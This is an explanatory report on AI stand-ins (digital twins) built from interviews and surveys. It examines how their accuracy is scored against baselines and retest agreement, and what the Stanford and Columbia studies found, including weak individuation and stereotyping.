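# AI stand-ins built from interviews: how reliably they state a person's opinions

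## How a stand-in is built and how its accuracy is measured

A stand-in is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that answers questions as one particular real person would. Researchers and companies also call it a digital twin, generative agent, clone or persona agent. The model works from a record of what that person, the source person, has said about their own life and views, often in an interview with another AI. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that the American health company CVS Health used 400,000 stand-ins in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile, the startup that supplied them, claims an accuracy of 85–99%, but Dina notes that these are the company's own figures and that critics contest the premise.

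A percentage like that means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, describe two studies that tested the same stand-ins and reached opposite conclusions because they scored them differently.

### From interview to answer

Building a stand-in usually starts with an interview. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk by voice with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a fixed script and added its own follow-up questions. The researchers checked transcripts against 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten, some basis for inferring the answer to about four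 in ten, and neither for roughly half. An elicitation gap is an error that arises because the interview never drew out information the model needed, and no later step can repair it.

The software then stores a record, which serves as the stand-in's memory. This can be the full transcript, a summary, or a set of notes that the system revises as it goes. Summaries and notes risk memory drift, where summarising or merging moves the record away from what the person said. Park and colleagues give an example, though they don't mean it as a warning. An interviewee, asked about childhood, mentions being born in New Hampshire and having really enjoyed nature there. The interviewer software's running notes turn this childhood memory into a present-day trait, "outdoorsy with potentially a lot of time spent outdoors". In that study, the software used the notes only to choose its next question, and the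 stand-ins worked from the transcript itself. A system that kept only the notes would carry the change into every later answer.

A language model can use the memory only through its prompt, the text it receives along with each question, so something has to select what goes in. A single interview can go in whole, since Park and colleagues' interviewees spoke about 6,500 words on average. A record that grows over months of conversation may not fit, or may bury the useful remark among thousands of others. If the search misses the right passage, the model does no better than if the interviewer had never raised the topic. Selection also has to account for people changing their minds after the interview. A remark from March can be an accurate record and still a bad guide to what the same person thinks in November. The search has to prefer a newer remark if the memory holds one, but better searching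 won't help if the memory holds only the old one.

In the last step, the model answers in the person's name. Park and colleagues' prompt tells the model to answer each question exactly as this person would, and the model must choose one of the listed options even if the transcript contains nothing relevant. This is reasonable for a survey item, since a guess is often right. In open conversation, the same behaviour produces confabulation, a fluent, confident statement about the person that nothing in the record supports. Ask Me Anything, a small commercial service, advertises a remedy on its web page *A personal AI built from your own words*. An AI interviews the customer, then answers as the customer would and labels every reply Known, Inferred or Unknown. The labels are only as good as the system's ability to tell these categories apart, which is itself a hard problem.

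An accuracy score doesn't show why a stand-in got an answer wrong. A wrong answer about gun control counts the same whether the interviewer skipped the subject, a summary misstated the person's view, the person changed their mind or the model made something up.

### Accuracy, baselines and retest agreement

Researchers measure a stand-in's accuracy by asking it held-out questions, which are questions the source person has answered, with the answers withheld from the model. They then compare the stand-in's answers with the person's. This comparison is necessary because sounding human isn't evidence that a stand-in resembles its source. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) treats general human-likeness and resemblance to a particular person as logically independent. A well-written fictional character, for example, is human-like without resembling a particular person.

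The simplest score counts identical answers:

exact-match accuracy = questions with identical answers / all questions

This suits multiple-choice questions with unordered options. On a rating scale it is harsh, because a 6 in place of a 5 counts as badly as a 1 in place of a 5. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore measure distance. They take the mean absolute deviation, which is the average size of the difference between the person's answer and the stand-in's, and divide it by the range of the scale:

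distance-based accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation / range)

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the stand-in answers 6, they differ by 1 out of a possible 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Scores of this type are high almost regardless of how the model answers. Random answers to Peng and colleagues' questions scored 0.629. If people's true answers are spread evenly over a continuous scale, a stand-in that always answers at the midpoint scores 0.75 on average.

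A stand-in's accuracy therefore needs to be compared with baselines, and three matter most. The majority baseline predicts the sample's most common answer for everyone, or the average answer on rating scales. The no-information baseline is the same model's score when its prompt contains nothing about the person. The demographics-only baseline is its score when the prompt contains just a few facts such as age, sex, education and party. A stand-in that beats the no-information baseline has used some information from its record. To justify a two-hour interview, it should also beat the demographics-only baseline, since survey firms already have those facts on file.

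The majority baseline shows how high a score can go with no information about the individual. Some researchers object that it uses other people's answers to the question being tested, which the stand-in never sees. That would make it an unfair competitor, but the source of the answers hardly matters when the baseline serves only as a reference point. The baseline also doesn't always require new data. When Park and colleagues took the most common answers from the public 2022 General Social Survey, the baseline was 56.3%, on a slightly smaller set of questions, compared with 59.3% when they used their own sample.

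At the other end of the scale, people do not fully agree with themselves. Retest agreement is how often they give the same answer when somebody asks again, usually two weeks later. In the Stanford data it was 79.5%. Dividing by it gives the figure that many reports of success quote:

normalised accuracy = accuracy / retest agreement

A score of 100% means that the stand-in matches the person's first answers as often as the person does when answering a second time. Low scores are harder to interpret, because a stand-in that knows nothing about the person still scores above zero.

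Suppose a thousand people answer a set of yes/no questions. On each question, 72% give the more common answer, and when asked again later, people repeat 80% of their answers. Stand-in A always gives the more common answer. It is right 72% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 72/80, or 90%. Stand-in B makes some use of what each person said and is right 76% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 95%. The two look about equally good by this measure, even though A gives the same replies for all thousand people.

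A more informative measure starts counting at the baseline:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy − baseline) / (retest agreement − baseline)

Stand-in A now scores 0 and stand-in B scores 4/8, or 50%. The two measures also differ on real data. When Park and colleagues gave the model only a person's ideology, party, race, gender and age, it matched 60.4% of answers. Its normalised accuracy was 76%, but it closed only about 5% of the gap between the majority baseline and retest agreement.

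The share can also be negative. Ahn and colleagues rescored stand-ins from a public dataset, Twin-2K-500, whose 2,058 participants had answered more than 500 survey questions. The stand-ins scored 72.65 out of 100 against a retest score of 81.63, so their normalised accuracy was 89%. Predicting the average of other people's answers for each participant scored 75.56. By the formula above, the stand-ins' share was therefore −48%. The share becomes unstable when the baseline is close to retest agreement. With a baseline of 78% and retest agreement of 80%, for example, one point of sampling error moves the share by 50 percentage points. Distance-based scores also favour predictions near the middle, so a stand-in can score lower than the average and still carry some information about the person.

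### Why retest agreement is not a strict ceiling

A predictor's accuracy can exceed a person's retest agreement. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes/no question 90% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers agree when both are the usual one (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are the unusual one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so this person agrees with themselves 82% of the time. A predictor that always gives the usual answer is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is about 110% (0.90 / 0.82).

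A person's two answers to the same question both contain chance variation, whereas a prediction can be free of it, so a prediction can match a person's answer more often than the person repeats it. Suppose a person answers a two-option question twice, independently giving their usual answer with probability p each time. The two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a predictor that always gives the usual answer is right with probability p. The predictor's advantage is therefore (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is positive for every p between one half and one. A prediction can also correlate more strongly with a person's answers than two rounds of those answers correlate with each other. In Twin-2K-500, the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.612 after Ahn and colleagues removed each question's average. Under their assumptions, this is also the share of the variance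 that is stable, so a perfect predictor of the stable part would correlate with a single round of answers at √0.612, or about 0.78.

Independence is a strong assumption. People may repeat answers they remember from two weeks earlier, which raises retest agreement, while real changes of mind lower it. Retest agreement is still a useful reference point, but if the true limit is higher, a stand-in that seems to have closed half the gap has closed less than half of the gap to the true limit.

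Brunet argues that the best clone would diverge from the original as the original would have diverged from itself. For the person in the example, such a clone would give the usual answer nine times in ten and the other answer once, and it would match the person 82% of the time. It therefore scores lower on exact-match accuracy than a predictor that always gives the usual answer, which would match 90% of the time. Someone who will ask a question only once and wants the likeliest reply is right to prefer that predictor, but Brunet's criterion seems better for simulating how a person behaves over many occasions.

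### Correlation across questions and correlation across people

Studies often also report a correlation, but the term covers two different measures. The first is calculated for one person across many questions, and it is high when the stand-in gives high answers to the same questions as the person does. The second is calculated for one question across many people, and it is high when the people whose stand-ins give high answers also give high answers themselves. Peng and colleagues point out that the Stanford team calculated the first while they themselves calculated the second, which explains much of why the Stanford correlations were so much higher.

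In a hypothetical survey, people rate three statements from 1 to 7, and the average ratings are 6, 4 and 2. A stand-in gives these averages as everyone's answers. Ana's own ratings are 7, 4 and 2, and Ben's are 5, 4 and 2. Across the three statements, the stand-in's answers correlate at 0.99 with Ana's and 0.98 with Ben's, simply because both of them rate the more popular statements higher. On the first statement alone, Ana and Ben differ by two points, but the stand-in gives 6 for both. Because its answers don't vary between people, no correlation can be calculated, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

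Psychologists who study how well people judge each other's personalities measure accuracy in two ways. *Accuracy in Judging Others’ Personalities* defines profile accuracy as the correlation between a judge's ratings and one person's actual traits, taken across traits, and trait accuracy as the same correlation for a single trait, taken across people. A judge can score well on profile accuracy by knowing what people are typically like, because most people resemble the average person, as *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* explains. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting the average first and checking whether the judge gets the remaining deviations right.

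Ahn and colleagues applied this reasoning to stand-ins, using data from Peng and colleagues' studies. The correlation across questions averaged 0.350 for the stand-ins and 0.415 for a prediction that used other people's average answers. Peng and colleagues had computed the correlation across people, which averaged 0.20. This second correlation better measures individuation, the degree to which a stand-in's answers differ from generic ones in the way its source person's do. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) likewise found that stand-ins can reproduce average effects while giving little information about which individuals depart from them.

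With the averages removed, Ahn and colleagues' stand-ins for Twin-2K-500 explained 5.28% of the variance in people's deviations from those averages, out of about 61% that was stable enough to predict. In Peng and colleagues' data, the share explained was 4.44%. This share is small but specific to the individual. It fell below 0.04% when Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study.

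Correlation across people is also limited, because it does not measure how close the predictions are to the actual answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Stand-ins built from demographics might predict 3 for both, while stand-ins built from a full record might predict 3 and 5. Both sets are equally accurate, since every prediction is off by one point. The full record puts the two people in the right order, which is useful to somebody who wants to know which of them feels less in control, but its predictions are no closer to what they said.

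## The Stanford interviews with 1,052 people

Park and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, released the first version of their study in 2024, using stand-ins that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 2026 they rebuilt every stand-in on a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and corrected several errors in their analysis. Both versions use the same participants, interviews and survey answers.

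### The sample and the interview

The survey firm Bovitz recruited the participants from an online panel in the summer of 2024, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. The sample only approximated the population. People without a high school diploma made up 2.3% of it against a target of 10.6%, and Democrats made up 35% against a target of 27%. Participants received $60 for the interview and a first round of surveys, and $30 more for repeating the surveys two weeks later. By Bovitz's count, 1,458 people finished the first round and 1,052 of them finished the second.

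The main results cover only those 1,052, which makes the stand-ins look slightly more accurate than they are. When the researchers also built stand-ins for 415 of the people who hadn't come back, accuracy was about four points lower. These people had also done worse on comprehension checks during the economic games, so some of them may have been answering carelessly, and a model can't predict careless answers from an interview.

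The interview script came from the American Voices Project, which interviews a cross-section of Americans about their lives. Park and colleagues wanted a script written by outsiders so nobody could say they had fitted the interview to the test. They shortened the script to 99 questions, mainly by cutting details of household spending. It starts with the person's life story, then covers family, neighbourhood, daily routine, the police, politics, race, health, religion, money and work.

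The AI interviewer introduced itself as Isabella, told people that it was an AI, and read each scripted question aloud word for word. After about four seconds of silence from the person, the software transcribed the reply and passed it to GPT-4o. The prompt also contained the model's running notes on the person, the last 5,000 characters of conversation, and the scripted question restated as something the interviewer had to find out. GPT-4o first wrote a few sentences on whether it had found this out yet, then the next thing to say. For example, the interviewer moves on when someone asked about their occupation says "I am a dentist", but has more to ask after a vague remark about a happy childhood.

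Time limits for the questions ranged from over ten minutes for the life story to five seconds for who shares the household bills. The AI interviewer had instructions not to press anyone who refused to discuss a subject. It asked each person 82 follow-up questions on average, though the number varied a lot. Everyone got follow-ups, so the study can't show how much they added. In a small pilot of 35 interviews, people conducted ten and the AI conducted the rest. Stand-ins built from the AI's transcripts predicted survey answers as well as those built from the human interviewers' transcripts.

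### From transcript to predicted answers

After the interview, participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, and played five economic games, which are short exercises in dividing or risking real money. Two weeks later they repeated the questions and games, but not the interview. The stand-ins had to match the first-round answers, and comparing the two rounds gave the retest agreement, which is how closely participants matched their own earlier answers.

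Some survey questions were near copies of interview questions. The interview and the survey both asked, for example, whether the person's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while they were growing up. To find these overlaps, the researchers had a language model compare all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions. They checked every match by hand and had an independent coder go through 500 pairs to look for matches the model had missed. They then removed 27 of the 177 multiple-choice questions, most of them about facts such as education, marriage and religion, and scored the stand-ins on the other 150.

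The stand-ins needed no training. The software put the whole transcript into each prompt, along with up to four survey questions. The first version, which used GPT-4o, needed two extra steps. The model wrote notes on each transcript in the role of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and then reasoned through every answer option before choosing. Neither step made a difference with Opus 5.5, so the researchers dropped both.

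The researchers also gave the same model other information about each participant for comparison: a few demographic facts, a paragraph of self-description, the participant's other survey answers, or the interview transcript and those survey answers together. The stand-ins built from survey answers never received the answer to the question they were predicting, but they did receive answers to related questions. For example, the information used to predict someone's view of sex before marriage included that person's view of sex between young teenagers.

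### The 85% figure

The 2024 version reported 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested. Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*, a reporter's account of trying the system, describes the results of people and their stand-ins as "85 percent identical" on average. If that were true, the stand-ins would have agreed with people more often than the roughly 80% of the time that people agree with themselves. Brunet correctly describes the accuracy as a substantial fraction of people's own consistency.

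On the 150 questions that the revision uses, GPT-4o's interview stand-ins gave the same answer as the person 65.6% of the time, or 83% after normalising. Someone who trusted the press figure of 85% would expect 15 wrong answers in every 100, but the stand-ins gave about 34.

### Accuracy in the 2026 revision

With Opus 5.5, the interview stand-ins' accuracy rose to 69.4%. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the majority baseline and retest agreement each method closes.

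| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer (majority baseline) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Participant's own short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
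| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned open model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing 69.4 by 79.5 gives the interview stand-ins a normalised accuracy of 87%. (Park and colleagues calculate the ratio person by person and get 88%.) Giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75% on this measure. Out of 150 questions, the most common answer is right on about 89, the interview stand-in on 104, and the person answering again on 119. The two-hour interview therefore adds about 15 correct answers out of a possible 30.

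The participants' self-descriptions added almost nothing to the stand-ins' accuracy. A typical one mentions age, family, hobbies and a liking for travel, which are little help in predicting someone's answer to a question about welfare spending.

The 75.2% in the table comes from Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and train further. Park and colleagues trained it on the interviews and answers of some participants and tested it on others. Before this training, it scored 69.0% with the same inputs. When they trained it on demographic facts alone, it scored only 62.2%, so the training helps mainly when the model also has a detailed record of the person. A practical drawback is that the model learned from hundreds of other people's answers to the test questions, and nobody has such answers for a new question.

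Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard and much simpler statistical technique that uses no language model, did almost as well under the same conditions. They reached 72.6% accuracy from people's other survey answers and demographics. To match the interview stand-ins, they needed about 200 other people's answers to a question, while the stand-ins needed none. The trees were worse than the language model at predicting opinions from interviews. When the researchers converted each transcript into a list of numbers and gave the trees that, accuracy was 61.6%, slightly below what the trees reached with demographic facts.

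Better models may not raise accuracy much further. For 50 participants, the researchers kept the transcript and prompt the same and changed only the model. Accuracy rose by five points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which tied with Opus 5.5 at about 70%. Giving Opus 5.5 more time to reason made no difference. Missing information explains part of this plateau, since adding survey answers to the interview raises accuracy. But training raised Qwen's accuracy by six points using material it already had, so prompted models also don't use some of a person's record.

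The stand-ins also scored lower on answers people gave later. The survey answers in a stand-in's memory came from the same round as the answers it had to predict. When the researchers used the second round for scoring, the score for stand-ins with both interview and survey answers fell by 2.1 points, to 70.7%. The score fell by 0.9 points for interview stand-ins and 0.1 for demographic ones. Some of what the survey answers add therefore seems to reflect how people answered on that occasion more than their lasting opinions. The lower figure is the better guide for anyone who plans to consult a stand-in weeks after building it.

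These numbers are averages, and one person's stand-in can be much more or less accurate. In a subsample of 100 people whose stand-ins used GPT-4o, accuracy averaged 64%, with a standard deviation of seven percentage points. The interview stand-ins were least accurate for political moderates, compared with other ideological groups. Moderates were also among the people whose own answers changed most over the two weeks.

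Three of the authors have since founded Simile, the company that supplies stand-ins to CVS Health, and a fourth holds equity in it. The authors designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They registered their main analyses in advance, but not the survey-based, combined or fine-tuned versions that produced several of the best scores.

### Personality and economic games

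The personality questionnaire measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The main score here is a correlation across one person's five traits. It was 0.73 for stand-ins built from demographic facts, 0.83 for those built from the interview, 0.86 for those built from interview and survey answers, and 0.95 for people who retook the questionnaire themselves.

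The 0.73 is less impressive than it looks. On the questionnaire's five-point scale, demographic stand-ins missed a person's trait scores by 0.65 points on average, the same error as giving everyone the sample mean. The interview reduced the error to 0.57, and interview and survey answers together reduced it to 0.47, compared with 0.30 for the retest. So the interview gives the model some information about an individual's personality. It also leads the model to exaggerate somewhat, since the gaps between a person's high and low traits were typically about 10% wider in the stand-in's version. When each trait was compared across people, the correlation averaged 0.56 for interview stand-ins and 0.86 for the retest.

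The stand-ins built from interviews predicted people's choices in economic games no better than guessing the sample mean. In one game, participants decided how much of $5 to share with a stranger. In another, they could send money to a second player, who received three times the amount and chose how much to return. In the rest, they chose how much to return as the second player, how much to put into a shared pot, and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stand-ins' average error was 0.27 with demographic facts, 0.28 with the interview, and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the sample mean for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 on average when they were retested.

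In two of the games, the interview barely changed the model's default choices. Without any information about the person, Opus 5.5 sent half its money to the second player in one game and put half into the shared pot in the other. Interview stand-ins sent 51% and contributed 54%, while the real participants sent 68% and contributed 74%. The interview did help slightly in predicting who would give more than others. Within each game, the correlation across people averaged 0.11, compared with 0.04 for demographic facts and 0.44 for the retest.

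Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves and what they value, but not how those values turn into choices when money or reputation is at stake. This fits the results, but the interview script also never asks about anything like these games, which could explain them too. A stand-in may still give a fair account of what a person would say about generosity, but its forecast of how much that person would give is no better than a guess at the average.

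### How much of the interview the model needs

The researchers deleted a random 80% of the question-and-answer pairs from every transcript, leaving roughly 36 of about 180. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the remaining fifth kept 74% of the full interview's accuracy advantage over demographic facts. The drop was small because one mention of something is enough for the model, and people reveal the same things about themselves many times in two hours.

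A 24-minute interview might not work as well as a random fifth of a long one. The random fifth still touches on work, faith, health and politics. The first 24 minutes of this script would cover the person's life story, a turning point in it, and their family and friends, and would end before politics came up. The result is therefore more useful to people who already have a long transcript than to those who hope to avoid recording one.

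In a second test, GPT-4o rewrote each transcript as a bare list of facts, such as the person's home town, siblings and number of marriages. Stand-ins using these lists scored 68.7% and kept 91% of the interview's lead. The content of people's answers evidently matters far more for this test than their wording. However, multiple-choice questions are an easy test of a summary, because a stand-in can choose the right option without knowing the person's reasons or reservations. GPT-4o also made each list in a single pass from the full transcript, which leaves much less room for memory drift than repeated rewriting.

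### Retrieval and inference

A model can get a survey answer from an interview in two ways. It can retrieve an answer the person has already given, perhaps while talking about something else. For example, someone who says during the health questions that they are too ill to work has answered a survey question about employment. The model can also infer an answer by combining what the person said with general knowledge. An interviewee who has been on disability benefits for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work.

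Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and check whether each of the 150 answers was stated in the interview or could be inferred from it. On average, a participant had stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions. The interview offered some basis for inferring the answers to about another 31%, bringing the total to 41.4%. The model found no basis for the remaining 59%. Because the same model also made the predictions, these shares describe what Opus 5.5 could find, and a human reader might have classified some answers differently.

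The inferences vary widely in quality. The one about the supervisor is nearly a deduction. In another case, the model counted a person's statement that they were very liberal as a basis for inferring their view on the death penalty. That inference will be right for most people who describe themselves this way, but a stand-in is supposed to give the individual's view, even if that person is a liberal who supports executions.

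A Scientific American reporter talked with their own stand-in, which made one correct guess and one wrong guess about things the reporter hadn't told it. Asked whether the family had dogs when the reporter was growing up, it correctly said yes, although the reporter had mentioned only the dogs that relatives have now and a Colorado childhood full of camping trips. Asked for an embarrassing memory, it described falling onto a table of snacks at a college party, which never happened. Nothing in its answers showed which guess was more likely to be right.

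The gaps are largest for questions about opinions. The table below shows accuracy by type of question, and its second column gives the share of questions for which the interview offered some basis for an answer.

| Type of question (number) | Answer given or implied in the interview | Demographic facts | Interview | Interview and survey answers | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting (67) | 26% | 62% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
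| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 24% | 61% | 65% | 69% | 79% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and class (18) | 72% | 45% | 66% | 68% | 76% |
| Facts and behaviour (35) | 70% | 65% | 80% | 81% | 85% |

Stand-ins built from interviews beat those built from demographic facts by 15 points on questions about facts and behaviour and by 21 on self-descriptions, but by only four or five on attitudes. Attitude questions make up nearly two thirds of the test but account for only about a third of the interview's overall advantage. The headline figure of 69.4% is therefore a weaker guide to opinions than it seems. Michael Bernstein, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that two hours can't capture a whole person but seem to be enough for a sense of their attitudes. By this breakdown, however, the interview helps least with attitudes.

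The script partly explains this. Its main block on voting, politics and race allows about 16 minutes in total, and none of its questions mentions abortion, guns or the death penalty, all of which the survey covers. These gaps come from what people were asked, and a different script could narrow them. Adding survey answers to the interview already narrows them somewhat, raising accuracy on attitudes by about four points and on facts by only one.

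### Do the interview and the test cover the same ground?

The interviewer asks people about their work, religion, health and politics, and the survey covers many of the same subjects. A high score might therefore show only that a language model can copy answers from a conversation onto a form. Park and colleagues first address this by removing 27 duplicate questions. This changed the interview stand-ins' score, which would have been 72.4% with the duplicates left in. The independent coder found only one duplicate that the model had missed among 500 pairs, so few can remain.

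Removing duplicate questions still leaves answers that people gave in passing, which count towards the 69.4%. As a rough estimate, copying those answers explains at most four points of the nine-point lead over demographic stand-ins. This assumes that the model copied every one correctly and that demographic stand-ins get about 60% of these questions right, as they do on the rest, so copying would add 40% of 10.5%. More than half of the lead would have to come from something else.

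The researchers' own tests support the same conclusion. In a sample of 59 people, they dropped the 30 survey questions that interviews were most likely to answer outright, and the interview stand-ins still led the demographic ones by 9.5 points of normalised accuracy. Dropping another 30 that were the easiest to infer reduced the lead to 8 points. With Opus 5.5, interview stand-ins were about five points ahead even on questions for which the transcript offered no clear basis. Party and ideology can't explain that advantage, because the demographic stand-ins already had both. Park and colleagues say they don't fully understand where it comes from. Perhaps the transcript contains many hints that are each too weak to count as a clear basis but help when combined.

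This answers the charge of copying. It does less to answer a broader objection, that the interview and the survey both cover American life and politics broadly, so they share subjects even without sharing questions. The researchers tested how much this matters for survey-based stand-ins, using GPT-4o on 100 people. When they withheld only the question being predicted, accuracy was 64.3%. When they withheld the whole section of the survey it came from, accuracy fell to 60.2%, which suggests that roughly half of the advantage over demographic facts had come from answers on related subjects.

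The interview ablations deleted passages at random, not by subject, so they can't show whether an interview helps predict opinions on subjects it didn't cover. A direct test would be to cut everything a person said about politics and then ask the stand-in political questions. The closest available evidence is the five-point lead on questions without a clear basis in the transcript. It suggests that some knowledge of a person carries over to new subjects, though much less than the headline figure implies. The interview didn't help at all in the economic games, which are further from anything in the script, but the games also involve real money, so they differ from opinion questions in more than subject.

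Park and colleagues acknowledge that collecting an interview about fashion wouldn't be worthwhile if the task concerned exercise and fitness. Their figures are good evidence of how well a stand-in fills in a broad social survey after a broad interview about someone's life. The 69.4% figure is probably too high for questions on subjects that never came up in the interview, such as a new product or a proposed law.

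## The Columbia test on new questions

People mostly want stand-ins to answer questions they haven't yet asked the person. To test this use, Peng and colleagues, a team of 23 researchers based mainly at Columbia University, invited people who already had stand-ins to take part in 19 new studies between April and June 2025. The studies covered subjects such as online advertising, hidden hotel fees and luxury sweaters. The team then asked the stand-ins the same questions and published the results in *Science Advances* in 2026. According to the press release, which Scimex published as *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, the stand-ins performed more like generic personas than like the people they were based on.

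### The records and the new studies

The Columbia stand-ins were built from survey answers, not interviews. The answers came from Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues introduced in *Database Report* (2025). Participants spent about 145 minutes on its questions over four rounds. More than half of the questions (279) come from personality tests, and another 85 measure cognitive abilities. The rest cover demographics, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biased judgement, and shopping, such as whether the person would buy a certain bottle of laundry detergent for $5.98. Nothing in the survey resembles the life story that opens the Stanford interview.

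Of the people in the dataset, 1,784 joined the new studies, each taking part in seven or eight on average. Peng and colleagues registered 164 outcomes and the basic scoring in advance. The outcomes included people's willingness to share a news story and how fair they thought a fee was. For each stand-in, the software pasted the person's entire record, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The prompt instructed the model to answer as this person, stay consistent with the earlier answers, and allow for human uncertainty, bias and cognitive limits. When an experiment showed different people different versions of a question, each stand-in got the version its source person had seen.

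### Small gains from a long record

| What the model received | Distance-based accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model a person's full record, rather than nothing about them, cuts its average error on a seven-point scale from 1.60 points to 1.51. The improvement over giving it only 14 demographic facts is small enough to be chance. Predicting other people's average answer for everyone is slightly more accurate than any of these methods. On the 133 outcomes that Ahn and colleagues could rescore, the average scored 76.9 out of 100 and the best version of the stand-ins scored 75.8.

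The record is more useful for telling people apart. It raised the correlation across people from 0.145 to 0.197, and the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. It is still weak, about as strong as the link between height and intelligence. (The model with no information scores above zero because its answers changed with the version of the question, as people's did.)

The stand-ins' answers also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Ahn and colleagues' rescoring, the typical spread of the stand-ins' answers was 63% of that of people's answers.

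Peng and colleagues asked each new question only once, so they have no retest agreement to compare these scores with. Some of the shortfall could simply be people answering inconsistently. Ahn and colleagues estimate how much by treating each answer as a sum:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular view + chance variation

A person's general tendency is how high or low they answer across all questions, such as giving generous ratings to nearly everything. Their particular view is whatever else is stable about their answer to a given question. Someone who trusts doctors but not advertisers has particular views, which a stand-in needs to get right. In Twin-2K-500, participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. After Ahn and colleagues removed the question averages, particular views made up 54.8% of the remaining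 variance, general tendencies 6.4% and chance variation 38.8%. Stand-ins recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the particular views. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the particular views.

Ahn and colleagues estimate that the stand-ins in the Columbia studies recovered 9% of people's particular views. This assumes that people's answers in those studies are as stable as in Twin-2K-500. Unless the answers are far less stable than that, chance variation can't be the main reason for the poor results.

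The record might lack the relevant information, or the model might fail to use it. To find out, Ahn and colleagues trained ridge regression, a simple statistical model, on other participants' answers to each question, then used it to predict a person's answer from the same records. It explained 9.0% of the variance in people's deviations from the average, about twice the stand-ins' 4.4%. So GPT-4.1 used only about half of the usable information. But if roughly 61% of that variance is stable, the regression also failed to explain most of the stable part.

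Peng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with decision trees trained on up to 650 people's answers to each question. The trees' correlation across people stayed below 0.29. A better method might get more out of the records, but most of the shortfall seems to come from what people were asked. Their answers to five hundred questions about personality, reasoning and shopping don't reveal much about what a particular person thinks of targeted advertising.

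### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then described five patterns in the errors. They hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

Insufficient individuation means a stand-in's answers stay too close to those the model gives when it has no information about anyone. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the full-record stand-ins' answers differed by an average of 0.175 from those generic answers and 0.252 from the person's own. Chance variation in people's answers inflates the second figure somewhat.

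The privacy study is a clearer case. About 1,200 people each read a description of one of six advertising practices and rated how far it violated their privacy, with 1 meaning "not at all". For the three practices that involved no tracking of past behaviour, all 604 stand-ins answered 1, while the people's averages were 1.7, 2.1 and 2.7. For the other three, the stand-ins' answers varied, but their correlations with people's answers were between −0.07 and 0.09. The stand-ins still ranked the six practices in nearly the same order as people did on average, but they didn't predict which people were bothered.

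Stereotyping means relying on someone's demographic group instead of on what they have said. Answers from full-record stand-ins were closer to those from demographics-only stand-ins (0.132 away) than to the generic answers or the person's own. In one study, 600 people picked their favourite of six luxury sweaters, three for men and three for women. The stand-ins chose from written descriptions. Their choice was for the same sex as the person's choice 86% of the time, but agreement on the exact sweater was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A stand-in that matched the sex 86% of the time and picked at random among the three sweaters for that sex would score about 0.14, if all six sweaters were equally popular.

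Representation bias means that stand-ins are more accurate for some groups than for others. Across all 19 studies combined, Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. A study of attitudes to redistribution suggests one way such gaps can arise, though it didn't compare groups. Almost all the stand-ins said their father had finished high school and gone no further, which is wrong for people whose fathers had more or less schooling.

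The result for moderates is the opposite of Stanford's, where the interview stand-ins were least accurate for them. The scoring may explain the difference. If moderates tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale, their stand-ins will do better on a distance-based score, but not on the Stanford score, which counts only exact matches.

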